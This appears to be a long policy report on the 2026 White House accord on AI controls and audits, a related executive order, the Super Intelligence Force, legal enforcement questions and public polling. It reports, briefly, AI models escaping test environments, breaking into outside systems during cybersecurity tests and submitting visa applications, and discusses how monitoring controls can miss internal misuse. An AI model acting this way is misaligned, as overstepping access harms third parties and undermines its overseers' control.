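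Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, also objected to the choice of agency. She told Fortune that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. He argued that the Treasury and other agencies could not claim the president's privilege to keep advice private.

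The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, two weeks after Trump and six company leaders signed the 2026 accord. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may also share its model with a foreign government. Whether companies may share models matters to Britain, whose institute depends on them for early access.

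### Which models the government has reviewed

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any particular model going through the August framework. This is only weak evidence that companies are staying away, because the order provides for nondisclosure rules, the test that decides coverage is classified, and the order does not require companies to announce that they have submitted a model.

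The publicly known reviews came before the framework. Government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch and again after Anthropic repaired them, and officials reviewed GPT-5.6 in June. If Anthropic has kept its 30 June promise, designated government partners have also had early access to any later Anthropic model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The company did not promise to tell the public when it gives this access.

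## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026

The review process that agencies finished in August covers models that are nearly ready for release. The best-known incidents of that summer happened before that stage, during developers' own tests. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, and by 9 September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted technology leaders for lunch at the White House, and afterwards he and six of them signed a one-page promise about how companies should control their models.

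Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

### The four layers

The accord starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each signatory then promises four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes almost in full:

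1. The company runs controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
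3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model in training escapes its test environment and starts probing another company's servers, the controls should raise an alarm. The internal team should already have checked that the alarm works, and should now make sure engineers close the gap. The auditor should test the alarm separately, and the directors should read both sets of findings and press the company until it fixes the problem.

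Banks organise risk control in much the same way, with a risk team that checks the traders, auditors who check the risk team, and a board committee above them. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy a few days later, is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and has pointed to finance as an example, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. But a bank also has a federal supervisor who can read its internal reports and order it to change, and the accord has no equivalent.

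The promise about controls is the most ambitious part of the accord. It applies during training, which the June order's review mostly does not cover, and it addresses biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. The controls are meant to "ensure" that models do not hack, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Because "ensure" describes the purpose of the controls, the safer reading is that companies promise to have controls with that aim. On a stricter reading, a company would break the accord the first time one of its models got into a system it should not.

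The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices as models improve. The accord states that "over time" it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations, and that the companies will carry them out whether or not the law requires it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this wording does not support legislation now. A stronger statement was probably not possible, because Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation while some of the industry leaders were asking Washington for it, but the wording was mild enough for both sides to sign.

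### What the signatories left open

The accord does not require auditors to hold a licence or qualification. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. That worry is reasonable, because the field has few experienced auditors and slow licensing could leave companies with nobody to hire. But accountants who audit listed companies cannot own shares in their clients, and regulators inspect their work. Under the accord, a consultancy that earned most of its income from one developer could still call itself independent.

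California may supply the missing definition. Its new laws on independent verification organisations set up a process for validating AI auditors, and a signatory could hire an auditor validated this way. That would be slightly awkward for the Trump administration, which has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The auditor's task is also narrow, because it is to assess whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, if monitoring software looks only for attempts to reach the internet and catches those reliably, the auditor can report that it works, even if the model could steal passwords inside the company's own network without setting off an alarm. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a broader version of this complaint, saying that companies get to "define what counts as safety" and calling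 the accord "deeply unimpressive", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

The reports go to the board committee. The companies did not promise to publish them or show them to the government, whereas the 2023 commitments included public reports on models. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but people would have to base that confidence on knowing that a report exists.

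According to the Cato Institute, the audit record could also show courts, if something goes wrong, whether the company had been reckless or had run into a problem that nobody had foreseen. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can demand internal documents, which would make this possible but also gives a company a reason to ask its auditor for a short report with nothing alarming in it.

The accord gives nobody explicit power to stop a release. The board committee must make sure that the company fixes problems, but it could do so after the model is on sale. Some companies already go further. OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the authority to delay releases in 2024, and MercoPress, citing the BBC, reported that the company cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the signing. All six signatories had also agreed in the Seoul commitments of 2024 not to develop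 or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had set, but the accord contains no such promise.

Trump also signed the accord, but it doesn't require the government to do anything. The Cato Institute objects that companies still don't know when, how or on what grounds officials may intervene. A signatory could keep every promise in the document and still receive an export-control letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

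### The order renaming AI

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It has more legal force than the accord but concerns vocabulary. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full. Agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They must not "acknowledge the usage" of the older terms. Existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are, and statutes still refer to artificial intelligence because a president cannot amend them.

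A week before the signing, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On the morning of the signing, he said it was "not artificial" but "very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve AI's poor public image.

For now, SI has the same meaning as artificial intelligence in an existing federal statute, so the order changes nobody's legal duties outside the government. But it makes official documents harder to follow, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, while an agency's report on SI might be about software that sorts benefit claims.

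The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI. He had to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the legal definition of AI, and list the other laws that Congress would need to amend. No public version of the proposal appears to exist as of 5 December. This is weak evidence that he missed the deadline, because he had to send the proposal only to Trump and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

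The definition could matter a good deal if Congress adopted it. Trump wanted it to reflect systems that do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence. Such a definition might exclude ordinary software that screens job applicants or scores loans, and a law that applied only to SI would then not cover that software. Until Congress or a president acts, the old definition applies.

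### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the SI Force on Truth Social on Sunday 4 October. He gave no deadline in the post and did not explain what authority the group would have. Press reports of its charter provided details, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* summarises them.

Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four runs the government's own centre for testing models. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and the outside participants include David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie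 Wiles.

According to these reports, the SI Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, along with biosecurity. Its report to Trump, due within 120 days, must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the group adopted the charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

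At that meeting the officials asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to assess three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection across agencies. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which draws on the White House's account.

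The most concrete item on the group's agenda is a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which the accord does not require them to do. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton gave an example of why he wants such warnings. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said that officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again.

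The SI Force is considering whether to make this reporting mandatory. Congress could require it by statute, and Commerce could probably demand some of the information under the Defense Production Act, as it did under Biden. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting requirement, which did not specifically mention incidents, so in that respect Trump's officials are considering a stricter rule.

In an October interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the government will not simply rely on companies' word that they have done what they should. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. That would go well beyond the accord, but he did not announce it as policy.

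In a television interview on 17 October, also reported by MeriTalk, Clayton said Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". The SI Force has no publicly known power to investigate or punish anyone, but its members have such powers through their own agencies, and the group may mainly serve to coordinate them. Clayton believes existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

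In the same article, Clayton compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison supports his critics more than him, because federal regulators certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and Clayton has not proposed anything similar for AI models.

### The dates announced in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a list of dates that evening. This table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and its last column describes what people outside the company might learn.

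| Date | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes the standards |
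| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who would check whether the company is complying | That the meeting took place, if the company says so |

The White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where press reports in September had listed xAI.

The roadmap is the only item that companies have to announce, so it may be all that outsiders see. The board meeting is the weakest commitment. According to the statement as quoted by Reuters, companies "will aim to" hold one by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would still have done what it agreed to.

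The dates come in an odd order. An auditor hired on 31 December would have no agreed minimum standards to check against for another month. Directors who met on 31 January would be reviewing compliance with standards that had only just taken effect, so they could discuss little more than plans. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all five deadlines and reach the summer without a completed audit.

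Still, the December list improves on the accord. The accord's commitment to "partner with an auditor" had no deadline, so a company could have put it off forever while saying it still meant to comply. Now anyone can ask each of the six companies on 1 January whether it has an auditor.

### A company that hires no auditor

If one of the six companies has no auditor on 31 December but keeps telling customers through the spring that it follows the accord, the accord itself sets no consequence. Other signatories could complain, and Trump, who called the document "morally binding", could attack the company in public or steer federal contracts elsewhere. The most obvious source of a legal penalty is the FTC. The Cato Institute argues that because the companies made their promises in public, the commission has a way to punish them for breaking those promises.

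Federal law bans deceptive practices in commerce. The commission has set out its test for deception in a policy statement that dates from 1983, and it has three parts:

1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. The claim would mislead customers who were acting reasonably.
3. The claim is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do.

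The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any customer actually lost money.

The claim is easy to find, since the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and that the controls and audits would give their customers confidence. The December deadline is weaker evidence because the White House published it, so the commission would look for a statement by the company itself. It would also have to distinguish a broken promise from a deceptive one. A company still negotiating with an auditor on December 31 has missed the deadline but may have been sincere when it agreed to it. The case would be much stronger if, in the spring, the company were telling customers that it follows the accord while knowing that it had skipped a quarter of it.

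Whether reasonable customers would be misled depends on who they are. A bank's purchasing department might well read the accord and assume that an outsider had checked the model. Most people who use a chatbot have probably never heard of the accord. The company could also argue that everyone knew the accord was voluntary, but this is a weak argument, since a customer can know that a promise was voluntary and still believe that the company is keeping it.

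The commission would start with an advantage on materiality, because it presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to customers. The company would reply that nobody chooses an AI model because of who audits it, and might support this with survey evidence.

The company's best defence is probably that it signed a political document at the White House, next to the president, and was not advertising anything. The First Amendment protects political statements much more strongly than sales claims. That defence would fail if the company had put the accord in its sales material or in a contract.

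If the commission won or, as is more common, settled, the first result would probably be an order forbidding the company to make false claims about its audits. The order could also require regular assessments by an outsider. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to get money back for customers. In 2011, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, under an order requiring independent reviews of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that failed to hire an auditor could likewise be legally required to have one for decades.

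That would be a real penalty, but there are reasons to doubt it would happen. Investigations often take more than a year. Ferguson, whose commission would bring the case, is also a vice chair of the SI Force, and would have to decide whether to embarrass the president over the White House accord. Private citizens cannot sue under the federal law, though state attorneys general can enforce similar state laws, and some are keen to do so.

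A company can also avoid most of the risk by withdrawing. If it announced on 30 December that it no longer followed the accord, customers would have no false claim to rely on after that. Deception law punishes companies for misdescribing what they do but does not require them to act safely, so the Cato Institute's claim that the government has secured enforcement of the accord is too strong.

The companies are also unlikely to break the promise by hiring no auditor, since auditors cost them very little. They are more likely to hire a weak one. The commission would then have a much harder case, because it would have to show that the auditor was not "independent", a word the signatories did not define.

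### The antitrust question

The promise to meet and set standards creates a different legal problem, because the six companies compete with one another. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts accept most technical standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on how to log a model's attempts to reach the internet would carry little antitrust risk.

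If the signatories agreed that none of them would release a model until three months after its audit, the models might well be safer. But customers would get new products later, and no signatory would have to fear a rival releasing first. Antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of agreement. Arguing that a race between companies is dangerous might not work as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was the danger.

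Standards can also shut out companies that are not at the meeting. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a private association's meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. An AI safety standard that only closed models could meet would raise similar antitrust questions, because it would shut out developers who publish their model weights.

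Trump's signature gives the companies little protection from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court decided in 1940 that an agreement does not become legal because officials know about it or even quietly approve of it. Congress can grant exemptions, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if they join a formal voluntary agreement under the Act and comply with its rules and government supervision. There is no sign that the accord is such an agreement, although the White House could have tried to make it one.

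According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Private plaintiffs who win such suits can collect three times their losses, so the companies face legal risk even if Trump's Justice Department leaves them alone. Their lawyers will probably steer the meetings towards testing methods and away from release dates, so the hardest safety question, when to hold a model back, will be the riskiest for the companies to discuss together.

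### A start, a responsibility or a gesture

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", Pichai called it "historic and consequential", and Amodei described it as a way "to win safely". In a post reproduced by The Western Journal, Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, which should give people more confidence. This was an exaggeration, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but the four most prominent American developers did. Amodei's later actions fit Zuckerberg's description of the accord as a start, since by November he was proposing that Congress make outside testing and risk assessments mandatory.

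The administration emphasizes responsibility. Trump described the arrangement as self-policing, and Clayton says of an AI product that hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible." A model that acts on its own gives its developer an obvious excuse for avoiding responsibility, and the accord makes that excuse harder to use. American courts let juries consider a company's own rules and the customs of its industry when they decide whether it was careless. Someone whose servers a model had broken into could therefore ask why the developer lacked controls that it had publicly called "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The argument might also work against a developer that never signed, if enough of the industry followed the accord. The accord could have more effect in ordinary lawsuits than at the FTC, though only after somebody had been harmed.

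Critics say the accord is a promise without enforcement. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could lead to "only minimal safeguards". Crowell & Moring notes that many developers already had internal safety teams, so the accord's first two layers may change little at the leading companies. The external auditor is the newest part for most of them, and the least detailed.

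MercoPress places the accord in a wider disagreement between governments. At the United Nations a week before the signing, Burnham had called for "a single set of global principles and standards", while Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had rejected regulation before harm occurs. The accord let Trump show that he had a safety policy without accepting common rules. That was useful to him whether or not the audits turn out to be any good, which is a reason to give little weight to the signing and more to whom the companies hire.

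## How the public received these initiatives

The companies that signed the 2026 accord wrote that its controls and audits would give their customers and the public confidence. No published poll is known to have asked about the accord itself, so whether it did is unknown. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times that autumn, and their results are useful if one distinguishes support for AI safety rules, trust in AI companies, and approval of how a leader handles AI. People can hold these opinions in any combination. For example, someone could want strict rules, distrust Meta and still think that Trump is handling AI well.

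### A poll released the day after the signing

Quinnipiac University released a poll on 30 September 2026, the day after the signing. It interviewed the 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), so none of them could have known what Trump and the companies would sign. A separate Quinnipiac poll of voters, released on the day of the signing, was also too early to measure reaction to the accord.

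In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of adults said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. That result is less informative than it looks, because almost anything can count as a guardrail. Trump had written that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and a supporter of the accord could use the same word for its audits.

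Quinnipiac also asked about requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour and 9% against. Under the accord, companies instead promise to follow standards that they write themselves. Most of the 86% therefore probably wanted more than the accord offers, although nobody asked them to compare the two.

The poll of 1,202 people had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.8 points, but pollsters weight responses to match the population, which makes the results less precise. That imprecision hardly matters when 86% are on one side, and differences in wording between polls matter much more.

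In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A few days earlier, CBS News and YouGov had surveyed 2,051 adults, and very few thought AI should be stopped completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Both results can be right, since a temporary halt for safety tests is much milder than stopping AI completely.

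The administration's main argument for going fast is competition with China. In Quinnipiac's poll of adults, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but it was unclear how they would rank this against safety, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. In Quinnipiac's poll of voters, nearly eight in 10 favoured safety over the race to dominate AI, according to The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked adults to rate several government priorities separately. About eight in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

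### Government rules or company promises

The best evidence from after the signing is a poll of one state, Georgia. For the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters between 7 and 15 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Nearly seven in 10, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

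Trump had described the accord as self-policing, so the poll question was close to the accord's central idea. But the question, as the newspaper reported it, did not mention the accord, and many respondents may never have heard of it. Without a matching poll from September, the result also can't show whether the signing changed anyone's mind.

The share of people who prefer government rules on AI depends on which alternatives a poll offers. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, asked voters in competitive congressional races to choose between regulatory guardrails and no regulation. In AIPI's *New Polling*, 81% chose guardrails, while 6% in the Senate races and 8% in the House districts chose no regulation. The summary describes this as support for mandatory rules, but the question as reported had no option for the voluntary promises that the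 White House was about to offer. A Harris poll for Harvard found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

Support for government oversight of AI falls when people have more options. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters separately about the tech industry, the federal government and the states. 54% said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. When Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, asked 1,000 adults in August who should oversee AI, 18% chose an industry coalition and another 11% chose an association of industry leaders that Congress would oversee. Among daily AI users, those shares were 29% and 18%.

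People also have more specific views on safety rules than on who should write them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety tests, 89% wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% thought the federal government should be able to block a risky system. The accord has an outside auditor, but it does not require publication or give the government power to block systems.

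Some parts of the accord would probably be popular on their own. In a 2025 Gallup survey, most Americans favoured testing by independent experts, and most supported companies working together on shared rules, as the signatories promised to do. Most also favoured government regulation, so they may have thought of company cooperation as an addition to the law.

### Distrust of companies, and of the government

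In Quinnipiac's poll, 29% of adults had not much trust in the leaders of AI companies, 45% had none at all, and 3% had a lot. A poll by Bentley University and Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively*.

In a Verasight poll, 43% of respondents thought that rules drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People may therefore find safety measures less believable when a president announces them alongside the executives who will carry them out, though nobody has tested this directly.

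The lowest figures for trust come from a late-2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters commissioned by Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes Republican efforts to override state AI laws. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". The word "adequately" makes it easy to answer no. The poll also offers some evidence about Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which he signed six days after the results came out. Among independents, 68% said they would be less inclined to vote for Democrats in Congress who voted for a ban on state AI rules. Because the question was about Democrats supporting a bill, the result shows that the policy was unpopular but is little guide to how people viewed the use of an executive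 order.

Public distrust extends to the government as well as companies. In early 2026, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that confidence barely changed through two presidencies with opposite policies, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026.

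Fathom (2025) found that 50% of Americans trusted tech companies to govern AI, more than the 35% who trusted the federal government but fewer than the 56% who trusted independent experts. The figure for companies is about twice Quinnipiac's figure for company leaders. Part of the gap may be a real decline in trust after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, but people also tend to think better of a company than of its chief executive. The preference for independent experts helps the case for outside audits, provided the public believes the auditors are independent.

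### Ratings of Trump's handling of AI

Polls on Trump's handling of AI are harder to interpret because people who dislike a president tend to dislike whatever he does, so it helps to compare them with his overall ratings. UMass Amherst's *Over Two-thirds of Americans Disapprove of President Trump’s Handling of Iran War* (2026) gives the overall ratings for August, and The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Favorite CNN Star Reveals His Latest Polling Disaster* gives that month's result on AI. The one-page *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the September figures. For October, the table sets the AP-NORC result on AI beside the overall rating in Pew Research Center's *Trump’s Approval Rating Drops* (2026).

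| Poll | When | Trump's handling of AI | Trump's job overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, 1,000 respondents | 21 to 26 August | 23% well, 57% poorly | 32% approve |
| *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | 15 to 16 September | 19% approve, 52% disapprove | 37% approve, 61% disapprove |
| AP-NORC on AI, Pew Research Center on his job | Both released 8 October | 67% disapprove | 30% approve, 68% disapprove |

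In October, almost exactly as many people disapproved of Trump's handling of AI as disapproved of his presidency, which suggests that many of them were rating Trump himself rather than his AI policy. The September poll is more informative because it let people say they were not sure, and 29% did. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance overall, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure.

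Two weeks before the signing, many Trump supporters had no firm opinion on his AI policy, and they were the people the accord was most likely to win over. It is impossible to tell whether it did. The rise in disapproval from 52% in September to 67% in October is not evidence that the accord backfired, because one poll surveyed likely voters and the other all adults, and the share who give no opinion depends on how pollsters offer that choice.

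In the September poll, 76% of respondents put safety first and 12% put innovation first, but 55% thought Trump put innovation first and only 13% thought he put safety first. Even among Republicans, 42% thought he cared more about innovation and 28% thought he cared more about safety.

Nobody has publicly identified who conducted this poll, and the document names no sponsor. Its description of the method closely resembles the one in AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a June survey that also had 1,007 likely voters from web panels and adjusted for whether people passed attention checks. The same firm may well have conducted both, but many firms work this way, and the match does not show that AIPI paid for the September poll. The September poll's results on Trump's ratings are in line with those of named pollsters, which is some reassurance. Its results on safety and innovation deserve more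 caution, since a sponsor with a cause has the most to gain from how those questions are worded.

### Opinion in 2023, and in Britain

Polling on the July 2023 commitments has the same timing problem as polling on the accord. YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for AIPI from 18 to 21 July, and the companies made their commitments at the White House on 21 July, so the poll mostly shows what people thought before they could have heard of them. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, and 56% supported a federal agency for it, with 14% opposed. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

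AIPI and YouGov surveyed 1,118 people in early September 2023, after the commitments and eight weeks before Biden signed his executive order. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent the creation of AI smarter than humans. The order's reporting duty fell far short of this.

These results are very similar to those of 2026, when 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to slow or stop AI development. Pollsters changed the wording and the groups they surveyed, so small differences between the years are not meaningful. But there is little sign that three years of pledges, orders and summits had satisfied the demand for rules. At most, the announcements may have kept opinion from hardening further.

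The evidence on Britain is thin. Axios cited a survey in which 62% of British adults wanted to see laws and regulations on the use of AI. The survey predates the Bletchley summit, and it covered the use of AI in general, whereas Labour promised to regulate only a handful of developers. A 17-country study by the accounting firm KPMG, published in early 2023, put confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI at 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States. Most British adults thus wanted a law before either party had promised one, but many doubted that the government could regulate AI well. That doubt may have made it easier for ministers to wait.

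### The November exit polls

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026, held five weeks after the signing, provide better evidence of public opinion on the data centres that run AI than on AI safety. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called the subject a major factor. The two networks have traditionally shared one exit poll, so both results probably come from the same interviews.

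Exit polls have an advantage over the others because they reach people who voted. They can show that AI had become an issue Americans voted on, but not what anyone thought of the accord, because the published questions did not cover it and someone who liked the accord could still vote against a nearby data centre.

Opposition to data centres is partly connected to worries about AI itself. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to the idea. But an August 2026 survey suggests that the two are only fairly loosely connected. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), published in Talking Points Memo, reports that 65% of the 1,000 adults surveyed opposed having a data centre in their community. When people explained their views in their own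 words, 28% raised the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Safety measures such as an external auditor for Anthropic's safety controls would not address local concerns such as the water supply.

The researchers also argue that opposition to data centres helped the Democrats. People who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link held after controlling for party, ideology and demographics, so it wasn't just that Democrats dislike data centres more. This doesn't prove that data centres changed votes, because many Democratic candidates campaigned against them, and people who had already decided to vote for those candidates may have adopted their view. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted predominantly Republican.

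Ballot measures are firmer evidence because voters were deciding on the policy itself. They approved 40 of 41 measures to limit the building of data centres, including an outright ban in Ohio. These state and local laws were binding, while the federal government was relying on voluntary promises. The accord had not calmed the public about AI in general, but it was unlikely to do so in five weeks.

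### Whether people mind executive action

A person might like a safety rule and still object to a president making it alone. Political scientists study this with survey experiments. All respondents read about a president pursuing the same policy, but they are randomly assigned to read either that he worked through Congress or that he acted alone. If the two groups' ratings of him differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the method, because the policy was the same.

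Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski argue in *No Blank Check* (2022) that the public cares a good deal about how presidents make policy. Americans in their surveys were mostly wary of presidents acting alone, and in their experiments people thought less of a president who did so, even when they agreed with his goal. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner reached a different conclusion in 2017 after running five survey experiments. They found that people did not instinctively reject unilateral action as a threat to the Constitution, but judged it mostly by whether they supported the president's party and liked the policy.

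Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December. Asked to choose one regulator for AI, only 11% chose the president, compared with 28% for the industry, 26% for state governments and 24% for Congress. Reeves and Rogowski would expect people to be reluctant to give a president this job. But somebody who preferred Congress might still have accepted a presidential order while Congress did nothing.

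Christenson and Kriner's view fits the ratings of Trump better. In the September poll, 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI and only 4% of Democrats did. Opinions about safety are much less partisan. In the May poll by Fox News, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats wanted regulation to put the public's interests ahead of innovation. Because the parties mostly agree on the goal but divide when a question includes Trump's name, a poll question about "Trump's AI accord" would probably measure party loyalty more than opinion of external auditors.

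The research also fits some of these initiatives better than others. Reeves and Rogowski study the suspicion that a president is taking power that belongs to Congress. That suspicion could apply to Trump's order against state laws, or to the export controls on Anthropic's models, where officials used power over others without a new law. The accord is nearly the reverse case, because Trump forced nobody to do anything and its critics complain that the government took too little power. A president who uses a voluntary pledge may avoid criticism for looking overbearing but be criticized for looking passive.

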